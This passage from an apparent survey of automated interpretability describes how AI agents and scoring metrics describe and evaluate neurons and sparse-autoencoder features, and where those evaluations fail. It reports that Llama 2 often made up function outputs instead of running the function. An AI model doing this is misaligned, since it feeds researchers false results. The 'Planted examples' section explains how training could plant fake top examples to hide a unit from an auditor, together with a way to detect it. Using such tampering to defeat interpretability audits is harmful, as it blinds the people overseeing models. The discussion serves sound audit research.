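Suppose the 15 images that most activate a neuron all show dogs on grass. "Dogs", "grass" and "dogs on grass" fit these images equally well, so even a perfect summary of them can't settle which description is right. An AI agent, meaning a language model that can run programs and choose its next step from the results, can look for images on which the descriptions disagree. It might generate two new ones and measure the neuron's activation on each:

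| Image | If "dogs" is right | If "grass" is right | If "dogs on grass" is right | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A dog on grass | high | high | high | 9 |
| A dog on a sofa | high | low | low | 8 |
| An empty lawn | low | high | low | 0 |

Of the candidate descriptions, only "dogs" fits the results, but "furry animals" would fit them too. The agent might therefore test a picture of a cat on the sofa next, and broaden the description if the activation stays high. Describe-and-Dissect also uses generated pictures, but it tests its candidates only once, whereas an agent can use earlier results to choose each new test.

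### Functions with known answers

Nobody knows the correct description of a real neuron, so it is hard to tell whether an agent has found it. For *FIND*, Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) therefore wrote over 2,000 functions with known behaviour and had agents investigate them by choosing inputs and observing the outputs. Some functions did arithmetic or rearranged letters. Others imitated neurons by taking in a word and returning a number between 0 and 1 that measured how closely the word related to a hidden concept.

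In one session the hidden concept was road transport. An agent based on GPT-4 began with six everyday words, of which only "car" scored high (0.98). It then tried other vehicles and got 0.98 for "bus", 0.41 for "bicycle" and nearly zero for "boat" and "airplane". After a last round that included "motorcycle" and "helicopter", it correctly concluded that the concept was ground vehicles.

Another model tested each description by using it to pick which of three words belonged to the hidden concept, so guessing would score about 0.33. GPT-4's descriptions scored 0.56 on these functions when it had to choose all its own inputs. They scored 0.89 when GPT-4 ran no experiments but was given the results for ten preselected words, two of which fitted the concept. The agent tended to start with words like "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a concept as narrow as arachnids.

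Experiments helped more with functions that map one thing to another, such as countries to capitals. Some of these functions had exceptions for a particular region. GPT-4 scored 0.74 when it only saw ready-made examples, 0.78 when it only ran its own experiments, and 0.92 when it started from the examples and then experimented. For a real neuron, the agent can start from top-activating examples and vary them.

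The GPT-4 agent failed to adequately describe 48% of all the functions. Current models are much stronger and would probably do better. The weakest model in the study, Llama 2, often made up a function's output instead of running the function.

### Experiments on image neurons

*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that describes neurons in image networks. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, and writes short programs that can find the 15 images that activate a neuron most, generate or edit pictures, and measure activations. In one experiment, it added antelope horns to a picture of a horse.

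MAIA described 100 units in each of three networks. Human experts described a quarter of these using the same tools, and the baseline was MILAN, which only summarises the images that activate a unit most. The researchers used all three sets of descriptions to generate a shared pool of ideas for pictures. For each description, a language model chose the seven ideas that should activate the unit most and the seven that should activate it least, and an image generator drew them.

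Pooling makes the test harder to pass with an incomplete description. If a neuron responds to trains and dogs but the description mentions only trains, the model may choose a picture of a dog as one that should leave the neuron inactive. In all three networks, pictures chosen using MAIA's descriptions activated the neurons more strongly than those chosen using MILAN's. MAIA's descriptions often did about as well as the experts'.

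The researchers also made 85 artificial neurons with known behaviour, including some that respond to one thing only when another is present, such as a dog with a leash. Judges who saw the correct answer preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time and to the experts' 53% of the time. They preferred the experts' descriptions to MILAN's 83% of the time, though the experts had again described only a quarter of the neurons.

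MAIA's experiments also helped make a classifier more accurate, in a case close to the dogs-on-grass problem. Rott Shaham and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures of four dog breeds, each of which usually appeared against one kind of background. When they changed the pairings, its accuracy was 73.1%. They gave MAIA 50 informative neurons from the last layer and asked it to find those that responded to a breed whatever the background. It chose 22, and a new classifier that used only these reached 83.7%. Choosing neurons from MILAN's descriptions gave 78.6%, and choosing 22 of the 50 at random gave 70.5%.

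However, MAIA depends on its tools. The image editor sometimes removed the wrong object or none at all, so the picture didn't test what the agent intended. MAIA's descriptions improved with a better image generator and got worse when it could use only real images or only generated ones.

### Neurons in a monkey's brain

Similar tests can help describe biological neurons. In *Letting the Neural Code Speak*, Lad, Franke and colleagues (2026) studied 438 neurons in V1, an early visual area of the macaque brain, and 205 in V4, a later one. They used a "digital twin", a neural network trained on recordings from monkeys looking at natural images to predict the neurons' responses. This let them screen 1.2 million images, far more than a monkey could view.

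For each neuron, Google's Gemini 3.0 Pro read captions of the 15 images with the highest predicted responses and described what they had in common. It did the same for the 15 images with the lowest. An image generator then drew new pictures from the descriptions, and the digital twin predicted the neuron's response to them. In V4, pictures meant to excite a neuron produced a predicted response above the 95th percentile of its responses to natural images for 96.1% of neurons, compared with about 10% for random images. Pictures meant to suppress a neuron produced a predicted response below the 5th percentile for 97.6% of V4 neurons but only 56% of V1 neurons, perhaps because the simple patterns that matter in V1 are hard to describe in words.

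The researchers ran these tests only on the digital twin, so the results show how well the descriptions fit the twin, which may mispredict how the brain responds to unusual images. The researchers also did not revise a description after testing it. Their test could not have caught the mistake in the dogs-on-grass case, because pictures of dogs on grass would strongly excite a neuron that responds to any dog, and the description "dogs on grass" would pass.

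### Looking for counterexamples

In a language model, an agent can test a description by writing sentences. In *SAGE* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5 proposed four descriptions of a sparse autoencoder feature from the ten texts that activated it most. For each description, it wrote a sentence that should activate the feature if the description was right, checked the actual activation, and then accepted, rejected or revised the description. Neuronpedia described one feature as responding to negative contractions with "n't". The agent tried "won't" and "don't", which had no effect, and concluded that the feature responds to "can't".

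Han and colleagues compared the agent's descriptions with Neuronpedia's on ten features from each of four layers in three models. A new sentence written from a description counted as a success if it reached half of the feature's highest known activation. Averaged over the 12 layers, 59% of sentences succeeded for the agent's descriptions and 30% for Neuronpedia's. The agent's advantage was smaller when a simulator used the descriptions to predict activations on existing text, with an average correlation of 0.71 for the agent's descriptions and 0.64 for Neuronpedia's. The agent may have done better on the first test because it had revised its descriptions in a similar way, by writing sentences and checking whether they activated the feature.

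To show that a description is too broad, one needs a sentence that fits the description but leaves the feature inactive. "I won't go" would refute the "n't" description if the feature stayed inactive on it, whereas a random sentence about football would be useless as a test. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) look for such near misses among inactive sentences that resemble the activating ones. They also split a description into components and refine it step by step, exploring a tree of alternatives. They found that this improved the descriptions, and that near misses exposed biases in existing methods that easier comparisons hide.

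Descriptions can be much too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) reports a feature whose published description refers to third-person singular verbs, but the feature fires on the word "Hates" in film titles. Texts that a model wrote from the published description did not activate the feature. *SAEExplainer* uses activations to train the explainer, which could avoid a long series of experiments on every new feature.

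Claims about abstract abilities are especially prone to this kind of error. Researchers often look for "reasoning" features by comparing activations on text with and without reasoning. But a feature found this way might respond to a word common in reasoning, such as "therefore", rather than to the reasoning itself. *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical argument that sparse autoencoders may favour such simple cues over the more varied activity that accompanies reasoning. The paper proposes inserting suspected cue words into other text to see whether the feature fires, and having a language model search for counterexamples.

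### Several descriptions for one neuron

*NeuronScope* can give a polysemantic neuron several descriptions. GPT-4o writes long drafts from the neuron's top examples and breaks them into single conditions, such as "fires on the symbol #". A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings and picks one from each group. GPT-4o then rewrites each chosen condition for up to five rounds, with eight versions per round, and keeps the version that lets a simulator best predict the neuron's activations.

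The researchers tested this on 200 frequently active neurons in each of four layers of three models. Rewriting raised the average correlation by 0.05 to 0.10, for instance from 0.453 to 0.508 in layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Some of this gain may come from picking the highest of up to 40 scores. The method found about five meanings per neuron in Llama and between two and three in the other two models.

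*NeuronScope* may write more descriptions for a neuron than the neuron has meanings. An earlier method had described one Llama neuron as responding to American cities, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often with a university mentioned nearby. *NeuronScope* replaced this with three descriptions: the token "Rolla", towns known for an institution, and any town in the world. The last includes the other two, so these could be three guesses about one meaning. Testing the neuron on "Paris" and on a small town without a university would help show whether they are, but the method only rewrites descriptions and does not write new inputs to test them.

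### Finding a feature and then describing it

All these methods start with a unit that somebody has already chosen. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) adds a step that finds the unit. One agent takes groups of prompts, such as prompts in Spanish and prompts in other languages, and looks for features whose activations differ between the groups. A language model then screens the candidates. In a test on five language families, it kept between 0.2% and 4% of them.

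A second agent writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature according to a description and 12 similar ones that should not. It orders competing descriptions by their average rank across seven measures, then revises them. One feature's original description was about knowledge of technology and troubleshooting, and the revised versions all added that the text was in informal French.

After up to four rounds, one of the revised descriptions ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando treat this as a consistent improvement over the original description. But each original was compared with up to four revisions. With four, a revised description would rank first 80% of the time by chance if all five were equally good. The results for Gemini and Claude are close to that, and the result for GPT-4o mini is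 well below it. It would be fairer to choose one revised description in advance and compare it with the original on new prompts.

The individual tests are also noisy. Two of the revised descriptions of the French feature mean almost the same thing. In the test of one, the prompts that should have activated the feature produced activations 2.5 standard deviations above those for the other prompts, on average. In the test of the other, they were 0.7 standard deviations below. With so few prompts, an agent may revise its description in response to chance variation.

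The search step has stronger support. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando applied it to the neurons of a small model trained on Python code. Other researchers had already traced by hand how this model closes quotation marks, and the search found two of the four neurons they had identified in the first layer. The search can only find neurons that respond differently to the groups of prompts being compared. Here the groups were prompts with single quotes and prompts with double quotes, and one of the two neurons it missed responds to both.

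### Cost, confirmation and recall

Experiments cost more than a single summary. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando measured both on 26 features using GPT-4o mini. Experiments took 13 model calls and 0.61 cents per feature, while a summary took one call and 0.02 cents. At those rates, a million features would cost about $6,100 instead of $200. They estimate that experiments with the more capable GPT-5.4 would cost 12.4 cents per feature, or $124,000 per million. That is too expensive to run routinely on every feature, but affordable for a few hundred that matter to an investigation. With GPT-4o mini, experiments cost less per unit than Choi and colleagues' catalogue for Llama.

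Failed runs make the method more expensive. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with a newer model, GPT-4o, about 30 neurons in two networks got no description on the first attempt. The paper also tried several open models in place of GPT-4o, but they could not write programs that ran.

A more serious problem is that an agent may look only for evidence that supports its first guess. If it starts with "dogs on grass" and keeps generating images of dogs on grass, the neuron will respond every time. Rott Shaham and colleagues say that MAIA needs human supervision because of this bias and because it draws conclusions from too few images. As a partial safeguard, MAIA can have a new instance of GPT-4V describe the results without access to the earlier experiments. Requiring the agent to test inputs that should not activate the unit also helps, but it can only write such inputs for alternatives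 it has considered.

An agent might also know the answer already, because Neuronpedia's descriptions are public and a language model may have seen them in training. MAIA's programs identify a neuron by its number, layer and model, which would be enough to recall a published description. Withholding these details would make recall harder. Artificial functions are a better safeguard if they are new. Schwettmann and colleagues published theirs in 2023, so later models may have seen them, but the same code can generate new ones. Recall is less likely to explain the quotation-mark neurons, because a statistical test on activations, rather than a language model's judgement, picked them out.

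## How can one tell whether a description is right?

A description of when a unit fires can be too broad or too narrow. For the invented neuron that fires on Texan cities, "American cities" is too broad because it includes Boston, and "Dallas" is too narrow because it leaves out Houston. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the description that make the unit fire, and recall is the share of inputs making the unit fire that fit the description. "American cities" has perfect recall but poor precision, and "Dallas" has the reverse. Most common tests detect one of these mistakes much more reliably than the other. Even a perfect test of when a unit fires can't confirm a claim about how the unit affects the output.

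### Rare firing makes bad descriptions look good

Suppose a neuron fires on 1% of passages, and its description fits 5% of passages, including all of those on which it fires. Among 10,000 passages, the counts are:

| | Description fits | Description doesn't fit |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron fires | 100 | 0 |
| Neuron stays inactive | 400 | 9,500 |

In a common test, a language model uses the description to tell activating passages from an equal number of random inactive ones. With 100 of each, the model gets all the activating passages right and misclassifies about 4 of the inactive ones because they also fit the description, so it scores 98% overall. But of the 500 passages in the table that fit the description, only 100 make the neuron fire. The precision is therefore 20%, which means that if the description were used to predict firing in ordinary text, four out of five passages it picked out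 would be wrong.

One can correct the result for how rarely the neuron fires. If it fires on a share p of all passages, and the description fits a share r of the activating passages and a share f of the others, then

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

In the example this gives 0.01/(0.01 + 0.04) = 0.2. The correction requires an accurate value of f, which is hard to get for rare features. According to Paulo and colleagues, fewer than 0.01% of contexts activate a sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature. If p is 0.01%, a description that fits just one in a thousand inactive passages has a precision of about 9%. Paulo and colleagues tested each feature on 100 inactive excerpts. Nine times out of ten, a random sample of that size would contain no passage that the description wrongly fits.

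### Sorting existing text

The half-and-half test above is a version of detection, which Paulo and colleagues used to compare explainers. They also introduced fuzzing, which marks some tokens in each excerpt and has the language model decide whether the right ones are marked. For the Texan neuron, the mark might be on "Dallas" in one excerpt and on "yesterday" in another.

Suppose a feature fires on the word "will" only in documents about inheritance, but its description is just "the word 'will'". Fuzzing would hardly expose the mistake, because the marks in activating excerpts are on "will" and the marks in other excerpts mostly aren't. Detection would be more likely to expose it, since many inactive excerpts contain the word. But the description "documents about inheritance" could score well on detection without identifying the token, which is why Paulo and colleagues recommend using more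 than one test.

People also rated how well 81 descriptions matched about 700 excerpts. Their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.69 with fuzzing scores, 0.60 with simulation scores and 0.59 with detection scores. The correlation was lower for two tests that take less compute. One measures whether the description helps a language model predict the excerpt (0.34), and the other compares vectors that represent the description and the excerpt (0.32).

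Human ratings are also imperfect. Oikarinen and colleagues point out that raters who see only a unit's top-activating examples measure only recall. They would accept "animals" for a neuron that fires only on cats and dogs, because every example shows an animal. People can also write reference descriptions, judge whether a description is readable, or check its claims about the output. Feldhus and Kopf find such human evaluation less common in mechanistic interpretability than in related fields, partly because it is hard to decide what a polysemantic unit does.

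### Making new inputs from the description

Generating inputs tests precision more directly. If a description is "American cities", a model can write sentences about Boston and Denver, and the Texan neuron will stay inactive on them. For image networks, Kopf, Bommer and colleagues (2024), in *CoSy*, turned this into a standard test. An image generator draws pictures from the description, and the test compares the unit's activations on them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs. One score, the AUC (area under the curve), is the share of pairs, each with one generated and one control image, in which the generated image activates the unit more. Chance gives 0.5. The other is

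(average on generated images − average on control images) / standard deviation on control images

Kopf and colleagues checked CoSy on neurons in the final layers of four classifiers, where the correct description is the class name. The correct names had an average AUC of 0.98 or 0.99, and random names between 0.44 and 0.49. They then tested descriptions of hidden units in six networks. MILAN's averages ranged from 0.44 to 0.65, often close to chance, while CLIP-Dissect's ranged from 0.78 to 0.95. A third method, INVERT, reached 0.96 on one network, but it has an advantage because it chooses labels by the same kind of score. *LINE* (2026) may have a similar advantage, because it also generates images while looking for descriptions and uses CoSy as a benchmark.

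A description can also score low because the image generator can't depict it well. MILAN produced descriptions such as "white areas" and "nothing", which are hard to draw. Kopf and colleagues reply that a description should be understandable on its own. But a unit in an early layer might really respond to white areas.

Generated inputs are also poor at catching descriptions that are too narrow, such as "dogs on grass" for a neuron that responds to any dog. Using several descriptions to come up with the test pictures, as in the tests of MAIA, reduces this problem.

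### Testing a claim about the output

To test descriptions of effects, Paulo and colleagues use intervention scoring. They let the model continue a set of prompts, once normally and once with the feature steered. A scorer model then estimates how likely the description is, given each text:

score = average of [log p(description | steered text) − log p(description | normal text)]

A strong enough intervention on a feature can make a model repeat the same few words, and this effect is easy to describe whatever the feature normally does. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare interventions only at equal strength, which they measure by how much the model's next-token probabilities change.

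One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Features with low fuzzing scores had slightly higher intervention scores on average, so a feature that does poorly on a test of when it fires may still have a function that can be described. As with other steering tests, these results may not hold at a feature's normal strength.

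### An audit of GPT-4's best descriptions

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested descriptions against both when neurons fire and what effects they have. They randomly chose 300 neurons from the roughly 1,700 in GPT-2 XL that, by their count, had GPT-4 descriptions with a simulation score of at least 0.8. OpenAI's count was just over 1,000.

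For the test of precision, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. For the test of recall, GPT-3.5 judged whether tokens on which the neuron fired, taken from a large collection of text, fit the description. The average precision was 0.64, the recall 0.50 and the F1 score 0.56. Randomly assigned descriptions had an F1 score of zero, so GPT-4's descriptions captured something real about these neurons, but they were far from reliable. One neuron described as "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia.

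Among these neurons, higher simulation scores did not go with higher F1 scores (the correlation was −0.1), although all the simulation scores were in a narrow range above 0.8. Huang and colleagues show how a poor description can score this high. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", and its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's simulation score used ten excerpts, five with top activations and five random ones. Unless one of the random excerpts contains "2001", the description looks perfect even though it is wrong about 2001. The audit was also strict in counting any activation above zero as firing, so a neuron with many weak, unrelated activations would have low recall even if the description fit its strong ones.

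Huang and colleagues tested whether neurons have the effects their descriptions imply. For example, they ran the model on the prompt "The year after 2023 is" but gave one neuron the activation it has when the year is 2000. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change from 2024 to 2001. They found no task on which changing a single neuron had this kind of effect.

They then changed many neurons at once. They used GPT-4's descriptions and scores to rank the neurons for concepts such as numbers, verbs and places, and swapped the activations of a growing share of the top neurons. On most tasks this had about the same effect as swapping randomly chosen neurons. Numbers were the exception, but even there the descriptions did much worse than simply choosing neurons whose activations tracked the relevant tokens. In the first layer, the top 20% of neurons by that measure accounted for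 80% of the effect, so the layer did contain neurons that mattered for these tasks, but GPT-4's descriptions did not identify them well.

The intervention results show that someone who wanted to edit how the model handles dates or places could not rely on the descriptions to find the right neurons. The descriptions could still be right about firing, which is what GPT-4 wrote them to predict, because a neuron can fire as described without being the model's only source of information about the year. Huang and colleagues accept that the descriptions can suggest hypotheses, but warn against basing decisions on them.

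Descriptions are hard to test partly because ordinary language is vague. More than 30% of GPT-4's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". Descriptions also commonly name a broad category and then a narrower one, as in "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods". It is unclear whether a neuron that fits this description should fire on a question mark, and therefore which results would refute the description.

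### Which measures detect a bad description

A poorly chosen measure can miss a mistake in a description even when the test data are good. Oikarinen and colleagues compared 18 measures by damaging correct descriptions. They started with neurons whose concept was known or well matched, and with labels marking the inputs that showed it. In one test they removed half the labels at random to imitate a description that is too narrow. In the other they added as many false labels as there were true ones to imitate a description that is too broad. A usable measure should give a lower score after either change.

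The table shows how often the score fell noticeably, averaged over vision and language models.

| Measure | Where researchers use it | Fell after removing labels | Fell after adding labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | People judging top examples | 99% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | Half-and-half detection | 99% | 54% |
| AUC, as in CoSy | Generated images | 53% | 100% |
| Difference in average activation | Generated images | 60% | 99% |
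| Correlation, top and random inputs | OpenAI's simulation score | 88% | 60% |
| Correlation, random inputs only | Linear Explanations | 99% | 100% |
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% | 100% |
| F1 | The audit by Huang and colleagues | 94% | 100% |

Only five measures passed: correlation on an unbiased sample, F1, IoU, cosine similarity and AUPRC, which summarises precision and recall across all thresholds. Cosine similarity still has a weakness, as it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. Oikarinen and colleagues also tested how well the measures identify the right description for neurons with a known function, such as those in a classifier's final layer, and correlation again did best.

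Most of the failures happen because neurons fire rarely. On simulated neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every measure except recall fell when the researchers added false labels. For the measures that fail, this drop shrinks towards zero as firing becomes rarer. In the earlier example, the correlation between fitting the description and firing is 0.44 across all 10,000 passages but 0.96 in the half-and-half sample, which makes the same description look almost perfect.

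### Good scores from random networks

Another way to check a score is to apply it to something that should fail. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) took Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the trained weights with random numbers. They then trained SAEs on both versions, had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, and scored the descriptions by fuzzing.

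In the largest model, the scores for trained and random networks overlapped. The test does not give high scores to every description, though, because scores fell almost to chance in a third version, where every occurrence of a token got a new random vector and no feature could consistently respond to a given word.

A random network gives the same token the same starting vector each time, and much of that information remains after the random layers. An SAE can therefore find a feature that fires on "Dallas", and the description "the word 'Dallas'" will be correct. Heap and colleagues found that features of random networks mostly responded to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. So a high score may well mean that a description is right about when a feature fires, but it does not show that the network learned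 anything to produce that firing.

The overlap is also not universal. Scores were relatively low for random versions of the smallest Pythia models, and Bricken and colleagues had found a clear difference between trained and random versions of their one-layer transformer. Other researchers found much more meaningful structure in networks trained on chess games than in random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that useful chess concepts, unlike words, are not already present in the input, so a random network cannot just pass them on.

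Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and made parts of the SAE random instead. One version fixed the directions that features add at random values, another did the same to the directions that determine when features fire, and a third let the added directions move during training but kept them close to their random starting points. On Gemma 2 2B, descriptions of features from these partly random SAEs scored up to 0.87, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. The partly random SAEs also came close on other standard tests, including one that edits the model's factual answers (0.73 against 0.72 for ordinary SAEs).

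These baselines are only partly random. With fixed output directions, the SAE still learns when each feature fires. In the third version, each direction keeps a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point, so up to 36% of its squared length can come from training. The second version is the most informative about descriptions of when features fire, because training can adjust only how easily a feature fires, not the direction it responds to. Random directions can be describable, which is consistent with what Bolukbasi and colleagues found in BERT.

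Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions, some much more frequent than others. Four types of SAE accounted for about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all frequent ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. Real activations may have a different structure, but the result shows that an SAE can pass a standard quality check and still miss most of what it was meant to find.

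### Scores that change from one run to the next

A single feature's score can also depend largely on chance. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) described and scored about 250 features from each of two language models. They repeated this with different text collections, different random draws of activating examples, a different explainer and reworded descriptions. Together, these choices accounted for more of the variation in scores than the type of SAE did. For simulation scores on Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation, and the type of SAE for less than 7%.

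Average scores were much steadier. The mean detection score on Pythia-160M stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four text collections. But the ten features with the highest detection or simulation scores on one draw overlapped with the ten highest on another draw little or no more than expected by chance. This may be partly because the features were similarly easy to describe, so small errors could reorder them. Even so, a researcher who picks "the best-described features" from one run may be picking at random.

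Detection was the most stable of the four tests that van der Ben and colleagues compared. Fuzzing was unreliable even when they only reworded the description. In Paulo and colleagues' study, however, fuzzing correlated highly with human ratings, although the two studies used different models, features and scorers.

### Scoring without the description

In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026), Chen examined how the items in such tests are built, using Neuronpedia's stored results from fuzzing tests in which language models judged features of GPT-2 Small. In activating excerpts, Neuronpedia's software marks only tokens whose activation is at least 30% of the excerpt's highest. In inactive excerpts, it marks as many tokens as are active at all in an average activating excerpt. Inactive excerpts therefore usually have more marks, with an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 in activating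 excerpts.

A simple rule that counts marks can exploit this. In one stored test, every inactive excerpt had two marks and every activating excerpt had one, so the rule got all 25 answers right. Over 500 features, it reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that had read the descriptions reached 0.838. The rule has to be given the number of marks that inactive excerpts get, but a version that used only the unlabelled marks still scored 0.902 on 500 new features, against 0.844 for the language models.

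Simulation data contain similar clues. Neuronpedia cuts many of its excerpts so that the strongest activation falls on the ninth of 17 tokens, and it fell there in 91% of the activating examples. Predicting activation on only that token gives an average correlation of 0.73 with the real activations.

The language models may not have used the clue. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that counting marks no longer helped, the score of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only 0.001. The gap between two SAEs of different sizes changed by 0.004, much less than the published difference of 0.03. Chen also tested a commercial model called Jev, which chooses among fixed answers instead of writing text, on passages cut at random places. Its simulated activations had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real ones when it was given the feature's own description, and 0.01 when it was given another feature's.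 So these tests can measure something about a description, and published rankings may still hold. But a fuzzing score of 0.84 is no evidence for a description if counting marks on the same items gives 0.97.

### Planted examples

Anyone who relies on these tests is assuming that nobody has tampered with the network. Someone who trains a model could change a unit's top examples, perhaps to hide the unit from an auditor. Suppose the Texan neuron normally reaches an activation of about 12. Extra training might make it also reach 40 on a few dozen unusual sentences about gardening. An explainer given the top 20 examples would then see only gardening, and a test that draws its activating excerpts from the same examples would confirm the resulting false description.

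Such a change may not noticeably affect the model's ordinary behaviour, because a unit's top examples can account for very little of its total effect, as Oikarinen and Weng found in ResNet-50. Sampling examples from the whole range of activations would make this kind of planting much easier to notice, since the Texan cities would reappear at activations of 12 and below.

### What a sound test needs

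A description can be tested properly only if it is specific enough to be shown wrong. "Related to Texas" is too vague, because readers could disagree about whether "cowboy" counts. A researcher could instead test "names of cities in Texas, with an activation above 1", provided they set the threshold before looking at the test data.

The researcher can then measure precision by collecting ordinary passages that fit the description and counting how many make the neuron fire. This avoids having to estimate a tiny error rate among inactive passages. In the example at the start of this section, about 20 of 100 fitting passages would activate the neuron, with a standard error of 4, which is enough to reject the description. For recall, the researcher samples passages from the neuron's whole activation range and counts how many fit. The explainer should not have seen any of the passages. The researcher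 should also check near misses such as Tulsa separately, because a random sample may contain too few of them.

Results vary with the examples drawn, so the researcher should repeat the process with new ones and report the spread. The researcher should also compare the score with the scores of another unit's description and of the best rule that ignores descriptions, all on the same items. To claim that training produced the pattern, the researcher should include a network with random weights in the comparison. Random directions from the same layer should be included if the claim is that this neuron is a better unit to describe than an arbitrary mixture of neurons.

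Testing a claim about a neuron's effect on the output requires an intervention. If a description includes the claim that a neuron promotes "Austin", the researcher can ablate the neuron on passages where it fires at its usual strength and check whether the probability of "Austin" falls. Ablating other neurons with similar activations and output vectors of similar length provides a baseline. If ablating the described neuron lowers the probability no more than ablating the others does, the test doesn't support that part of the description, even if the rest predicts the neuron's firing well.

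## Does a single neuron have a single meaning?

A neuron can have an accurate short description only if the inputs that make it fire have something in common. After 2020, many interpretability researchers came to doubt that most neurons meet this condition, and they turned to learned features such as those of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Publications in October and November 2026 argued that these researchers had given up on neurons too soon. The dispute is partly about evidence and partly about what counts as one meaning.

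### Cats, cars and superposition

The best-known evidence that a single neuron can have several meanings is the cat-and-car neuron in the image network InceptionV1. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. They rejected the idea that these share some subtle visual property, because images optimised to excite the neuron contained a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts.

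They did not think most neurons were like this. After thousands of hours of study, they believed that the typical neuron (or sometimes another direction) was understandable. But they wanted to work out a network's algorithms from the weights between its neurons, and neurons with several meanings make that hard. If two connected neurons have five meanings each, the connection between them stands for up to 25 connections between meanings, which nobody can examine separately.

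*Zoom In* also proposed an explanation. In one circuit, a car detector appeared to feed into a group of neurons that otherwise seemed to detect dogs. The researchers thought the network had spread its information about cars across these neurons so that later neurons could recover it from several of them together. They called this superposition, and suggested that it lets networks fit more features into a limited number of neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) developed the idea using small artificial networks.

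An even smaller example shows how it could work. Suppose a layer has only four neurons but has to keep track of six things. Each thing turns on a different pair of neurons, with an activation of 1:

| What the picture shows | Active neurons |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 1 and 3 |
| Violin | 1 and 4 |
| Snow | 2 and 3 |
| Bread | 2 and 4 |
| Ladder | 3 and 4 |

A neuron in the next layer can detect cars by computing ReLU(a₁ + a₃ − 1). A car gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A cat gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0, and a violin, snow and a ladder also give 0. Bread gives −1, which ReLU turns into 0. The other five detectors work the same way, so four neurons can store six things without error as long as each picture shows only one of them. If a cat and a ladder appear together, all four neurons are active and all six detectors give 1. Superposition therefore works best for things that rarely occur together.

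In this layer, neuron 1 responds to cats, cars and violins. A description could list all three, but it could not explain why they share a neuron, because the grouping is arbitrary and a different assignment of pairs would have worked just as well. No single neuron represents cars, either. The network represents them with a direction that combines neurons 1 and 3, and an SAE is a way of searching for such directions. Bricken and colleagues gave low scores to neurons and high scores to features, which seemed to support this approach.

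Researchers at Anthropic still treated neurons as polysemantic in August 2026, when Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) pointed out in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that features have a similar problem. Even a perfect set of features would not make the weights easy to read, because features in different layers interact through the residual stream, which has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Multiplying out the weights can therefore suggest a strong connection between two features that never interact in practice. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many of these connections joined features that were never active together in millions of tokens.

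Another argument against explaining networks through individual neurons does not rely on superposition. In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) compared AlexNet's neurons with its principal components. A layer's first principal component is the direction along which its activations vary most. Each later component is the direction of greatest variation at right angles to all the earlier ones, so there are never more components than neurons. In a user study, people found the most important components significantly easier to interpret than the most important neurons. The components also did better on two measures of how completely an explanation reflects what the network does, and relatively few of them accounted for much of the variation in the activations.

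Bau and colleagues had found that randomly rotating a layer of AlexNet made its units much harder to label. This is compatible with Dey and colleagues' result, because principal components are far from random directions. Neurons may be better units than arbitrary mixtures of neurons but worse than well-chosen mixtures. However, Dey and colleagues studied only one early image network and limit their advice to similar networks.

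### Lists of meanings

Some methods give each polysemantic neuron several descriptions, as *NeuronScope* does. PRISM, which Kopf and colleagues introduced in 2025, does this by sorting the texts that activate a unit into clusters and having a language model describe each cluster separately.

For neuron 1 in the example, this would give "cats", "cars" and "violins", which is more accurate than a vague phrase covering all three. But a clustering program can divide almost any set of texts into groups, whether or not the groups differ in meaning. *NeuronScope*'s overlapping descriptions of a neuron for American towns may be an example. A list also doesn't show whether its items share a neuron for a reason, which is the main question in the 2026 dispute.

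### The classic cases reread

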